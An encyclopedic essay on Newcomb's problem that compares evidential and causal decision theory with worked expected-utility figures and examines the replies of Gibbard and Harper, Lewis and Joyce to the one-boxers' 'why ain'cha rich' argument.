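# "Rational agents should win": Newcomb's problem and the test of rationality in early AI risk writing

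## Newcomb's problem and two ways of computing expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent takes either one box or two, and a predictor who foresaw the choice has already settled how much money the boxes hold. People who follow causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice, predictably leave with about a thousand dollars, while people who choose the other way leave with about a million. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that gap shows the theory to be wrong. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing about AI that could rewrite its own program, made earnings the test of rationality with the sentence "Rational agents should WIN."

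### The problem and its origin

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this, and you know that the predictor has finished its work, so nothing you do now can change what the box holds.

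| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing | The predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this happened at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and made it famous with his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The essay closed one loophole by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to toss a coin to decide. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he returned to the puzzle in 1974 and 1993.

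Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the right choice was obvious, but they split nearly in half over what it was. In a passage quoted in the article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he adds that large numbers on each side think "the opposing half is just being silly". Each side has a good argument, and the two arguments rest on principles that most people accept without question in ordinary life.

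### The case for two boxes and the case for one

The argument for taking both boxes has two cases. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off taking both. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this by removing the back of the opaque box, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but cannot signal to you. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, you will have $1,000 more if you take both.

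Decision theorists call this reasoning the dominance principle. If you prefer act A to act B whether or not some state of the world holds, and your choice cannot affect whether it holds, then you should do A. The last condition matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he doesn't study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled in advance, when studying makes him more likely to pass.

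The natural repair is to weight each outcome by its probability given the act. The student compares his chance of passing if he studies with his chance if he doesn't, and decides to study. When Nozick wrote, many philosophers already had a theory of this kind from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Newcomb's problem, this method reverses the answer. The million is very probably there if you take one box and very probably missing if you take both, so one-boxing has a much higher expected value, and the dominance argument starts to look like the student's excuse. A one-boxer can make the same point without any theory by pointing out that everyone who has taken both boxes so far has gone home with $1,000, and everyone who has taken one has gone home with $1,000,000.

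Two-boxers reply that the important difference between the student's case and Newcomb's is causal. Studying causes the student to pass, but taking one box does not cause the million to be there, because the predictor left before you chose.

### V and U

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper expressed this dispute as a difference between two formulas. Both formulas average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. D(A & S) is how much the agent values the outcome of doing A when the world is in state S. Here, one dollar counts as one unit of value.

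The first quantity is V:

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S given A) × D(A & S)

Here P(S given A) is the probability of the state conditional on the act, or how likely you should think S is once you learn that you have done A. V measures how good the news would be that you had done A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest V.

The second quantity is U:

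U(A) = the sum, over all causal hypotheses K, of P(K) × D(A & K)

A causal hypothesis is a full account of how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. David Lewis, who gave U this form in 1981, called such an account a dependency hypothesis. U uses the probability of each hypothesis K without conditioning on an act, because K already includes everything about what your acts can and cannot bring about. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest U.

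Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then V comes out as follows.

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For U, there are two causal hypotheses. Either the million is in the box whatever you do, or it is absent whatever you do. Let p be the probability of the first.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
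- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000, whatever the value of p. If you think the box has a 1% chance of being full, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000.

A causal decision theorist takes the predictor's record into account through p. Someone who is sure that she will take both boxes should think it only 10% likely that the opaque box is full, so her U for two-boxing is $101,000, the same as V. Someone who is sure that she will take one box should set p at 90%, which makes U $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for two. Causal and evidential theorists therefore agree about what a two-boxer can expect to take home, and one-boxers exploit this agreement with the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" The theorists disagree about what the two-boxer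 could expect if she took one box instead. The evidential theorist's figure is $900,000, while the causal theorist's is $100,000, because her opaque box is probably empty and leaving the transparent box behind would only lose her $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper defined U with conditionals where Lewis used causal hypotheses. They took the idea from Robert Stalnaker, who had proposed it in a 1972 letter to Lewis. They weighted each outcome by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Taking one box has no effect on the contents, so this conditional is as probable as the box being full, and the two versions give the same result in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's version has an advantage when chance is involved. If you never toss a certain coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed, and then the probabilities of "it would have landed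 heads" and "it would have landed tails" need not add up to one.

There is another way to locate the disagreement, and it explains why each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT and CDT share a single formula for expected utility and differ over what may count as a state. For EDT, the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts. For CDT, they must be causally independent of them. "The box is full" passes the causal test and fails the probabilistic one. "The predictor is right" does the reverse. It has a 90% chance whichever choice you make, so an evidential theorist can build a table on it:

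| | The predictor is right (90%) | The predictor is wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates the other now, and the averages are again $900,000 and $101,000. The causal theorist objects that this table hides a causal connection. The prediction has already been made, so your choice determines whether it is correct. You therefore can't treat its accuracy as given, just as the student can't treat his passing as given.

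### How good the predictor has to be

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for the problem to arise, although most tellings make it nearly infallible (Yudkowsky's is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right a thousand times out of a thousand). Let q be the predictor's accuracy. Then V for one box is $1,000,000 × q, and V for two boxes is $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. One box has the higher V when q is above 0.5005. The two theories therefore give different answers even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, when V is $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for two.

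Lewis (1979) stated the general result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. V is higher for one box if and only if the predictor's average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The average is the simple mean of the predictor's estimated reliability with people who take the thousand and its estimated reliability with people who decline it. If a second million would matter less to you than the first, r is somewhat more than 0.001 and the threshold rises slightly.

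Lewis wanted the low threshold because it makes the problem realistic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Lewis retold it with Newcomb's sums. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. To one prisoner, the other's choice plays the part of the prediction. She can't influence it, but if the two think at all alike, her own choice is some evidence of it, and that evidence needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. Some philosophers dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach anything about real choices. Lewis answered that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". This is a strong answer, but readers may doubt that people often reason alike enough to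 meet even a threshold of 50.05%.

Lewis would take both boxes however reliable the prediction. Some people who agree with him for predictors up to 99% reliable hesitate at 100%, because a perfect predictor seems to reduce the choice to a million dollars or a thousand. Howard Sobel, another causal theorist, argued that certainty changes nothing. The one-boxer gets her million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. At 100%, V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, while U is still $1,000 higher for two-boxing.

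### Why anyone wanted a causal theory

Philosophers saw a need for U because maximizing V looks foolish in a family of cases. V is nonetheless simple and handles the exam, and in Newcomb's problem maximizing it means choosing the act that goes along with a million dollars.

Yudkowsky has a clear example. A medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't chew it. That sounds like a reason to stop. Then a second study turns up a gene, CGTA, that most gum-chewers carry. The gene makes people prone to abscesses, and it also gives them a taste for gum. The researchers sort the deaths by gene:

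| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

People with the gene do better if they chew gum, and so do people without it, because saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, as laboratory work has shown. Gum looked deadly in the first study only because most people who chew it have the gene.

(The invented numbers don't quite fit together. No mixture of 89% and 8% can average 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% can average 10%. Nothing in the argument turns on this.)

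Suppose that 95% of people who chew gum carry the gene and 5% of non-chewers do. Then about 85% of chewers die, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. If you care only about survival and know nothing about yourself beyond these statistics, V is far higher for not chewing, because learning that you had chewed would be terrible news. But refusing gum doesn't remove the gene. It only deprives you of the protection. U is higher for chewing because, whether or not you carry the gene, chewing lowers your chance of death, by 3 percentage points if you surely lack it and 10 if you surely have it. Most people who think the case through want to chew, and deciding by a rule that favors not chewing seems to confuse making things better with arranging to receive good news.

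Philosophers usually call this Solomon's problem, after a version by Gibbard and Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do this tend to lose their thrones, but only because uncharismatic kings are more likely both to do it and to provoke revolts. Sending for her would be evidence of a coming revolt but would not cause one. Other versions use smoking and a gene for lung cancer. Yudkowsky chose gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and knowing this would make it harder for readers to accept the story's stipulation that it doesn't.

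Some defenders of EDT deny that the case counts against them. Their "tickle defence" holds that the gene must influence your choice through something you can notice, such as a craving. Once you notice the craving, you already have evidence that you carry the gene, and chewing gives you no more, so you may as well chew. But the defence's proponents think the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help anyone who adopted EDT to get the million.

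A rule that recommends chewing the gum because chewing helps in either state also seems to recommend taking both boxes. A rule that recommends taking one box because one-boxing is correlated with finding the million also seems to recommend giving up gum. In 1969, Nozick described cases with the structure of the gum problem and asked one-boxers why it is right to follow dominance there but wrong to follow it with the boxes. Gibbard and Harper thought there was no relevant difference, and most two-boxers agree. Yudkowsky thinks there is one, and his first piece of evidence is that a causal decision theorist would want to bind himself in advance to one-boxing but has no reason to bind himself to avoiding gum.

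Nozick said that he would take both boxes, but he granted that the case was less clear than the others. Yudkowsky also credits him with a compromise, on which a prudent agent computes both V and U and combines them with weights. With the 90% predictor, one-boxing leads by $799,000 on V and trails by $1,000 on U, so any weight on V above one eighth of one percent favors taking one box. A convinced causal theorist will not see this as a compromise, because even an agent who gives EDT almost no credence would still give up the $1,000.

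### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in its most recent large survey, in autumn 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 1,785 people completed the survey, but 714 of them skipped this question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Of the 1,071 who answered, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. A few endorsed more than one answer. Nozick's "almost evenly" still roughly describes the profession, though more philosophers favor two boxes than one.

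Of the 48 decision theorists who answered the question in the 2020 survey, 73% favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply.

The earlier survey, from 2009, suggests that two-boxing is more common among people with more philosophical training. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a forum post, reports that 18.4% of philosophy undergraduates chose one box and 16.1% chose two, while 21.3% of faculty chose one and 31.4% chose two. (These percentages include people who skipped the question, so they aren't directly comparable with the main results for 2020.) The post offers two explanations, which are that faculty have learned more and that they have been through more selection. If learning explains the difference, the specialists' view is evidence that two-boxing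 is correct. If selection explains it, people who already find causal reasoning compelling may just be more likely to become decision theorists. Comparing undergraduates with faculty at a single date cannot show which explanation is right.

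## The argument from riches and the replies of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce

Two-boxers accept that they end up poorer than one-boxers, but deny that this shows they chose badly. The taunt "why ain'cha rich?" has no premises to dispute, so we have to turn it into an argument before we can judge who is right. *Richness and rationality* (2018), a paper in *Synthese*, states the charge against causal decision theory in general terms: people who follow the theory can foresee that their decisions will leave them worse off than people who decide in some other way. For Newcomb's problem, the argument from riches runs like this.

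1. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same goal, which is to get as much money as possible.
2. One-boxers foreseeably get more money than two-boxers.
3. If two groups share a goal, and people who choose one way foreseeably do better by it than people who choose the other way, then the choice of the more successful group is the rational one.
4. So one-boxing is rational and two-boxing is not.

The problem stipulates that only money matters, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 also follows from the description. With the 90% predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that nobody needs to run the experiment to learn this. Lewis granted it on the two-boxers' behalf in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: "We knew what to expect." The dispute is therefore about premise 3.

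Premise 3 is false as it stands, though it is a good guide in most of life. If two gardeners want tomatoes and one of them reliably grows more, it makes sense to copy her methods. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares Lewis's title, gives a counterexample from air travel. Everyone who flies First Class is rich, and most people who fly Economy are comparatively poor. Both groups want to be rich, and the First Class group foreseeably does better by that goal, yet nobody should buy a First Class ticket in order to become rich.

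A one-boxer can repair the premise by requiring that a choice go with better results *on the evidence you have when you choose*. You already know how much money you have, so buying the First Class ticket would give you no evidence about your wealth. In Newcomb's problem you don't know what is in the opaque box, and your choice is excellent evidence about it. The repaired premise therefore rules out the ticket and still favors taking one box. But it is very close to evidential decision theory. Wells makes this objection to a common version of the argument, in which the rational option is the one with the highest expected return. The expected return in that version is V, so a causal theorist who accepted the premise would already have given up her theory.

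Wells thinks one-boxers should present the argument as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and one-boxers explain this by saying that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. This version of the argument doesn't assume a definition of rationality, and two-boxers have to explain the difference in wealth some other way. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce each did so, and thereby rejected premise 3.

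### Gibbard and Harper: a predictor who rewards irrationality

The oldest of these replies is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which they circulated as a working paper in 1976 and published in 1978. They argue that if someone is very good at predicting what people will do, and gives a fortune to those he expects to act irrationally, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." On this view, one-boxers get their millions because the predictor rewards a mistake, so their earnings don't show that one-boxing is rational.

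It is easy to invent cases where earnings plainly work this way. Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat much better, but this is no evidence for their theory.

Wells gives a parallel that is closer to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, which he calls Bluecomb, a highly reliable observer looked at you yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that you had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, and Green, who has green eyes, both play every month. Blue takes only the opaque box and nearly always makes $1,000,000, while Green takes both boxes and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue is richer because of his eye color, even though he gives up $1,000 every time he plays and Green gives up nothing.

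Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan. He fills the opaque box if the scan finds a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. According to Wells, E then plays the same role as blue eyes in Bluecomb. People with E often get the chance to win a million, and people without it rarely do. One-boxers are rich because they tend to have E, not because they choose wisely.

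The parallel leaves out a difference that matters to one-boxers, since Green knows the color of her eyes and you don't know whether you have E. If the observer is right 90% of the time, Green's opaque box is full one time in ten whatever she does, so she can expect $100,000 from one box and $101,000 from both. EDT therefore tells her to take both, as Wells acknowledges. But your choice is the best evidence you have about whether you have E, and if you take one box you can expect $900,000. An evidential theorist can thus agree with everything Wells says about Blue and Green and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. Bluecomb refutes premise 3 as it stands, because the richer group chose worse, but it does not refute the repaired premise. The comparison with eye color will mostly persuade people who already think that only causes matter.

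Gibbard and Harper's moral has a related weakness. It describes one-boxers as being paid for irrationality, but one-boxers don't think they are irrational. Lewis saw this problem and devoted most of his paper to it.

### Lewis: there was never a choice about the million

Lewis presented his reply at a conference in Pittsburgh in November 1978 and published it as a four-page paper in 1981. He begins by quoting and endorsing Gibbard and Harper's moral. He says two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

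A one-boxer who goes home with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 could otherwise have had nothing. Only the two-boxer took the larger of the two amounts available to her. Schwarz concludes that leaving with a million is "no great achievement" for the one-boxer, and that practical rationality means choosing well among the options you have.

Lewis changed Gibbard and Harper's "rewarded" to "*pre-rewarded*" in describing how the predictor treats irrationality, because "rewarded" might suggest that taking one box brings the money, which no two-boxer believes. The payment comes before the act and does not depend on it.

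In a comment on the website Arbital, Plommer (2017) separates two of Lewis's claims that summaries tend to run together. The first is that taking one box is irrational, because you would be arranging to get good news about the box without improving what is in it. The second is that the predictor has set things up to enrich people who take one box. Lewis therefore accepts that one-boxers really do win, but denies that their success is any credit to their choice.

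Lewis explains why it seems so obvious to one-boxers that they are choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. He thinks the two sides rely on different kinds of conditional sentence. An indicative conditional, such as "If the barometer falls, it will rain," is about what to expect if you learn that something is so. A counterfactual or subjunctive conditional, such as "If I pushed the barometer's needle down, it would rain," is about what would happen if you made something so. It is sensible to believe the first example but not the second. One-boxers are convinced by the indicative "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire," while two-boxers are convinced by the counterfactual "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both."

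Two-boxers need to restrict the second kind of sentence. People sometimes use counterfactuals to reason backward in time. Someone who insists on eight hours' sleep may say that if she had got up at six, she would have gone to bed at ten. Similarly, a one-boxer may say that if the two-boxer had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would have been there. Lewis sets aside such "back-tracking" readings and holds the past fixed when asking what would happen if you acted differently. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that defends the one-boxers, doubts that ordinary English conditionals always work this way, but it allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the meaning of the conditionals that define U. The stipulation can't settle whether those conditionals should guide a choice.

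Robert Stalnaker had applied the same idea to regret. In his letter to Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980), he observed that once you have taken both boxes, you should be willing to bet that you won't find the million, at odds of nine to one with the 90% predictor. If you had taken one box, you should have been willing to bet the other way. But this gives you no reason to wish you had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds without changing the contents of the box.

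### Must one-boxers accept the reply?

Lewis asked whether one-boxers must also accept this explanation of why two-boxers end up poorer. Gibbard and Harper's moral might be "common ground" that everyone should accept, whatever their theory of rational choice. One-boxers would then have to admit that a predictor can make irrational people rich, and their taunt would lose its force even by their own standards. Or the moral might be a part of two-boxer doctrine that one-boxers can consistently reject.

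Lewis wanted it to be common ground. He concluded, "I regret to say", that it appears not to be.

A one-boxer can agree that irrational people sometimes get rich by surprise. Suppose a wealthy woman predicts which shoppers will pay an extra dollar for a tin of coffee when an identical tin stands next to it at the lower price. She puts a million dollars in the bank account of each shopper she expects to overpay, and none of the shoppers knows about this. Overpaying is irrational on any theory, and nobody thinks the money these shoppers receive shows otherwise.

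Suppose she now announces the scheme, and everyone knows how accurate she is. This makes no difference to a causal theorist's choice, because the money is already in their account or it isn't, and the more expensive tin still costs a dollar more. But for an evidential theorist, paying the extra dollar is now strong evidence of being a millionaire, so it has become the act with the highest V. An evidential theorist who knows about the scheme therefore can't regard overpaying as irrational.

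This is why the moral isn't common ground. By the evidential theorist's standard, it is rational to choose a certain way if you expect that people who choose that way have received a fortune large enough to outweigh everything else. On her theory, a predictor can enrich only those irrational people who don't expect the reward. Two-boxers can't say the riches in Newcomb's problem are unexpected, because they know the predictor's policy and record before they choose.

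### Lewis's proof

Lewis proved the point by trying to build a Newcomb problem for the other side. In the original problem the predictor pre-rewards U-irrationality, since he leaves a million for people he predicts will make the choice with the lower U. Lewis supposes that the predictor changes sides and leaves a million only if he predicts that you will make the *V-irrational* choice, whichever that turns out to be. If neither choice is V-irrational, he will not leave the million. He is as good at predicting as before, and he has convinced you, or nearly convinced you, that he has predicted correctly. If Gibbard and Harper's moral were common ground, this predictor could make V-irrational people rich, as the old one did for U-irrational people.

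In the proof, C is your credence function while you are deliberating, meaning the probabilities you assign before you have made up your mind. M is the proposition that the predictor has left a million, A1 that you take only one box, and A2 that you take both. C(M/A1) is then the probability you give to the million being there on the supposition that you take one box.

V for one box is C(M/A1) × $1,000,000. For both boxes it is C(M/A2) × $1,000,000 plus the certain $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher V exactly when C(M/A1) is greater than C(M/A2) + .001, where .001 is the visible $1,000 as a fraction of the million. There are three cases, in which C(M/A1) is smaller than, equal to, or larger than C(M/A2) + .001.

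| Case | Assumption | V-irrational choice | Whom the new predictor pays | What you must therefore believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(M/A1) < C(M/A2) + .001 | One box | Predicted one-boxers | C(M/A1) is near 1 and C(M/A2) is near 0 |
| 2 | C(M/A1) = C(M/A2) + .001 | Neither | Nobody | Both are near 0 |
| 3 | C(M/A1) > C(M/A2) + .001 | Both boxes | Predicted two-boxers | C(M/A1) is near 0 and C(M/A2) is near 1 |

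In every row the last column contradicts the assumption.

Suppose the new predictor in case 1 is right 90% of the time, and that taking one box is V-irrational. He pays people he expects to be V-irrational, so he puts the million in the box when he foresees one-boxing. Knowing this, you give the million a probability of 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. V is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so one-boxing is V-rational, which contradicts the assumption.

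Case 3 assumes that taking both boxes is V-irrational, and it goes wrong in the opposite direction. The predictor now pays people he expects to take both. V for one box is 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, and V for both is 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $901,000. Two-boxing therefore has a much higher V, which contradicts the assumption.

This holds even when the predictor is far from perfect. At 51% accuracy, case 1 requires 0.51 to be less than 0.491 and case 3 requires 0.49 to be greater than 0.511, and both are false.

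Case 2, the tie, fails if you are quite sure that the predictor keeps to his policy, because both probabilities are then exactly zero, and 0 does not equal 0 + .001. It can hold if you are only nearly sure. Suppose you think there is one chance in a thousand that he left a million by mistake if you take one box, and no chance if you take both. Then V is $1,000 for each choice. Needing this small doubt doesn't help the two-boxers, because in a tie neither choice is V-irrational, so the predictor isn't rewarding V-irrationality.

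There is no consistent story in which the predictor foreseeably pays people for V-irrationality, because announcing that he will reward a choice makes that choice V-rational. He can foreseeably reward U-irrationality, though, because two-boxing has the higher U whatever you think the opaque box holds. Even if he announces a fortune for people who take one box, taking one box will still be U-irrational.

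Lewis concluded, "So it's a standoff." Two-boxers can consistently go on thinking that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers that the millions prove a great deal.

### A subject who already knows what she will do

When Lewis presented the argument, someone replied that the new problem might be possible after all, with V-rationality and U-rationality agreeing that you should take both boxes. The subject would reason that he is going to do the V-rational thing, and that the predictor knows this and pays only V-irrational people. There is then almost certainly no million for him, so the V-rational thing is to take both boxes and get his thousand.

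This is case 1, and the proposal is that its contradiction disappears. The probability of M given A1 is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A1 is true. If the subject is certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of A1 is zero, so C(M/A1) is undefined and Lewis isn't entitled to say that it is near 1.

Lewis replied that the subject can't be deliberating and also be certain of what she will do. If she is certain, her decision problem has collapsed, and there is no longer any distinction between V-rational and V-irrational acts for her. He took this point from Richard Jeffrey, whose theory uses V. If she is still deliberating, there must be something she doesn't know about herself. She might be unsure of her own credences, of how much she values the outcomes, or of which standard of rationality she will follow. Lewis thought the standard was the most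 plausible candidate in this story. But then she can't begin her reasoning with "I am going to do the V-rational thing", because she is unsure whether she will.

The objection works only if the subject is completely certain that she will take both boxes, and someone that certain does seem to have finished deciding. Someone who is almost certain may still be deliberating. A father who has never refused his daughter anything may go through the reasons for and against lending her the car, although he is almost certain that he will lend it. But near certainty doesn't change C(M/A1). Suppose that the subject is 99% sure that she will take both boxes, and that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers. The probability that she takes one box and finds the million is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. Dividing this by 0.01, the probability that she takes one box, gives a C(M/A1) of 0.9, the same as if she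 had no idea what she would do. It stays at 0.9 even if her chance of taking one box is one in a million.

*Two-boxing is irrational* uses the same undefined probability against the two-boxers. If you have decided to take both boxes and are certain that you will, you might justify this by saying that you would get nothing if you took one box. That counterfactual is fine. But you can't say that you *will* get nothing if you take one box, because your certainty makes the probability of finding a million given that you take one box undefined rather than low. All you can say in favor of two-boxing is that it gets you more than you *would* have got by taking one box.

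The paper argues that an aim of this kind can justify an act only if, together with your beliefs, it leads to an aim that you can state without a counterfactual. Suppose you want to make more on a deal than your rival would have made in your place, and you believe he would have made $1 million. This gives you the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million, and so a reason to turn down an easy $900,000. It gives you no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million. The two-boxer believes she would get nothing by taking one box, so her ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. She has no grounds for denying that one-boxing would achieve that too.

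A two-boxer will reject the principle. She wants as much as she can get from the boxes actually in front of her, and she sees no reason why this aim needs a further aim to justify it. Lewis had already said that counterfactuals are what convince two-boxers, so they would concede the point in dispute if they accepted a principle that demotes counterfactual aims.

Schwarz reached much the same verdict as Lewis when he reviewed a book by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. Ahmed accepts that you would get more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the opaque one, but he thinks this is beside the point because two-boxers so consistently do worse. Schwarz disagrees with him about the boxes, but admits that he can't defend his own way of comparing one-boxers with two-boxers without assuming something Ahmed denies. He thinks Ahmed is in the same position, and concludes that arguments from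 riches "always beg the question". Many philosophers have defended one-boxing. *The philosopher's paradox* lists Michael Dummett, Paul Horwich, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn among them, along with Bar-Hillel and Margalit, who did so as early as 1972.

A standoff is worse for one-boxers, though, because they put forward the argument from riches to refute CDT, and it fails to do that if two-boxers can consistently reject it. Two-boxers lose the stronger claim that one-boxers should, by their own standards, recognize the argument as flawed.

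### Joyce: Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, took up the taunt again in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes that he adapted from Howard Sobel. Greene (2018) quotes it in *Success-First Decision Theories*. A rich psychologist who can predict your choices stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that last Friday he predicted whether you would take it. If he predicted that you would refuse, he put $1,000,000 into your account that day. If he predicted that you would accept, he put in nothing. Refusing the bill corresponds to taking one box. Joyce's version makes it hard to imagine that refusing could help, because the psychologist either deposited the money three days ago or didn't.

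Irene refuses the bill and turns out to be a millionaire. Rachel accepts it and has $1,000. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist thinks will refuse. She and the psychologist both knew she was the type to accept, so she had good reason to think the million was not in her account. She took the thousand because it was the most she was going to get, whatever she did.

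Irene then asks a better question. Doesn't Rachel *wish* that she were like Irene? You might expect a causal theorist to say no, which would be absurd, since being like Irene would have made her rich. Joyce has her say yes. It would have been better for her to be the refusing type. Irene takes this as a confession that accepting the money was a mistake, and Joyce denies that it follows. When Rachel wishes that she were Irene's type, "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." (Yudkowsky quotes the whole exchange in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences.)

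Lewis explains why the two-boxer is poor, and Joyce also explains why the two-boxer can envy the one-boxer without giving up any of her views. If Joyce is right, the two-boxer's envy is consistent with her theory, even though it looks like a sign that she doesn't believe it.

### Can you separate a type from a choice?

Joyce's reply depends on a difference between Irene's type, which Rachel envies, and Irene's choice, which she doesn't. To see whether there is one, suppose the psychologist makes his offer to 1,000 people, half of whom refuse it, and has correctly predicted what 90% of each half would do.

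| | He expected a refusal | He expected an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the $1,000 | 450 people with $1,000,000 each | 50 people with nothing |
| Accepted the $1,000 | 50 people with $1,001,000 each | 450 people with $1,000 each |

People who refuse average $900,000, against $101,000 for those who accept, but within either column those who accept get $1,000 more. The table has the same structure as Yudkowsky's table of chewing gum and the gene, with the prediction in place of the gene. Rachel would like to be in the left-hand column, but she can't change columns on Monday, so she wants to be in the lower row of whichever column she is in. The 50 people in the bottom left cell have what she wants most, because the psychologist took them for refusers and they accepted. With a fallible predictor, then, a person's type and choice can differ, and Rachel's wish makes sense.

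This becomes stranger as the psychologist improves. At 99% accuracy only 5 people had Irene's options but chose differently, and at 100% nobody did. Rachel can still say that the type came first, on Friday, and the choice came afterward, on Monday. But with a perfect psychologist she could not have had Irene's type without making Irene's choice. If a genie granted her wish to be Irene's type, she would foreseeably make the choice she calls irrational.

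Causal theorists accept this. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper took "infallible" to mean that the predictor is in fact always right. Rachel can therefore say that if she had refused, the psychologist would have made his first mistake and she would have had nothing. This is consistent, but hard to believe about a psychologist who has never been wrong.

Rachel's claim to know her own type raises a different difficulty. She is entitled to say that she is the kind of person who takes the money only after she has decided. Lewis's answer to the objector applies to her as well. If she hasn't made up her mind, she can't be certain that she will accept, so she can't be certain that she is the accepting type. Using her type as a reason for accepting would assume the decision that the reason was supposed to support.

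Joyce says that Rachel thinks one should take the $1,000 "whatever type one is", which is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, applied to a bank account. Her type explains why she is poor, but dominance justifies her choice. Joyce's reply therefore shows that a causal theorist can admit to envy, but it gives a one-boxer no new reason to become a causal theorist.

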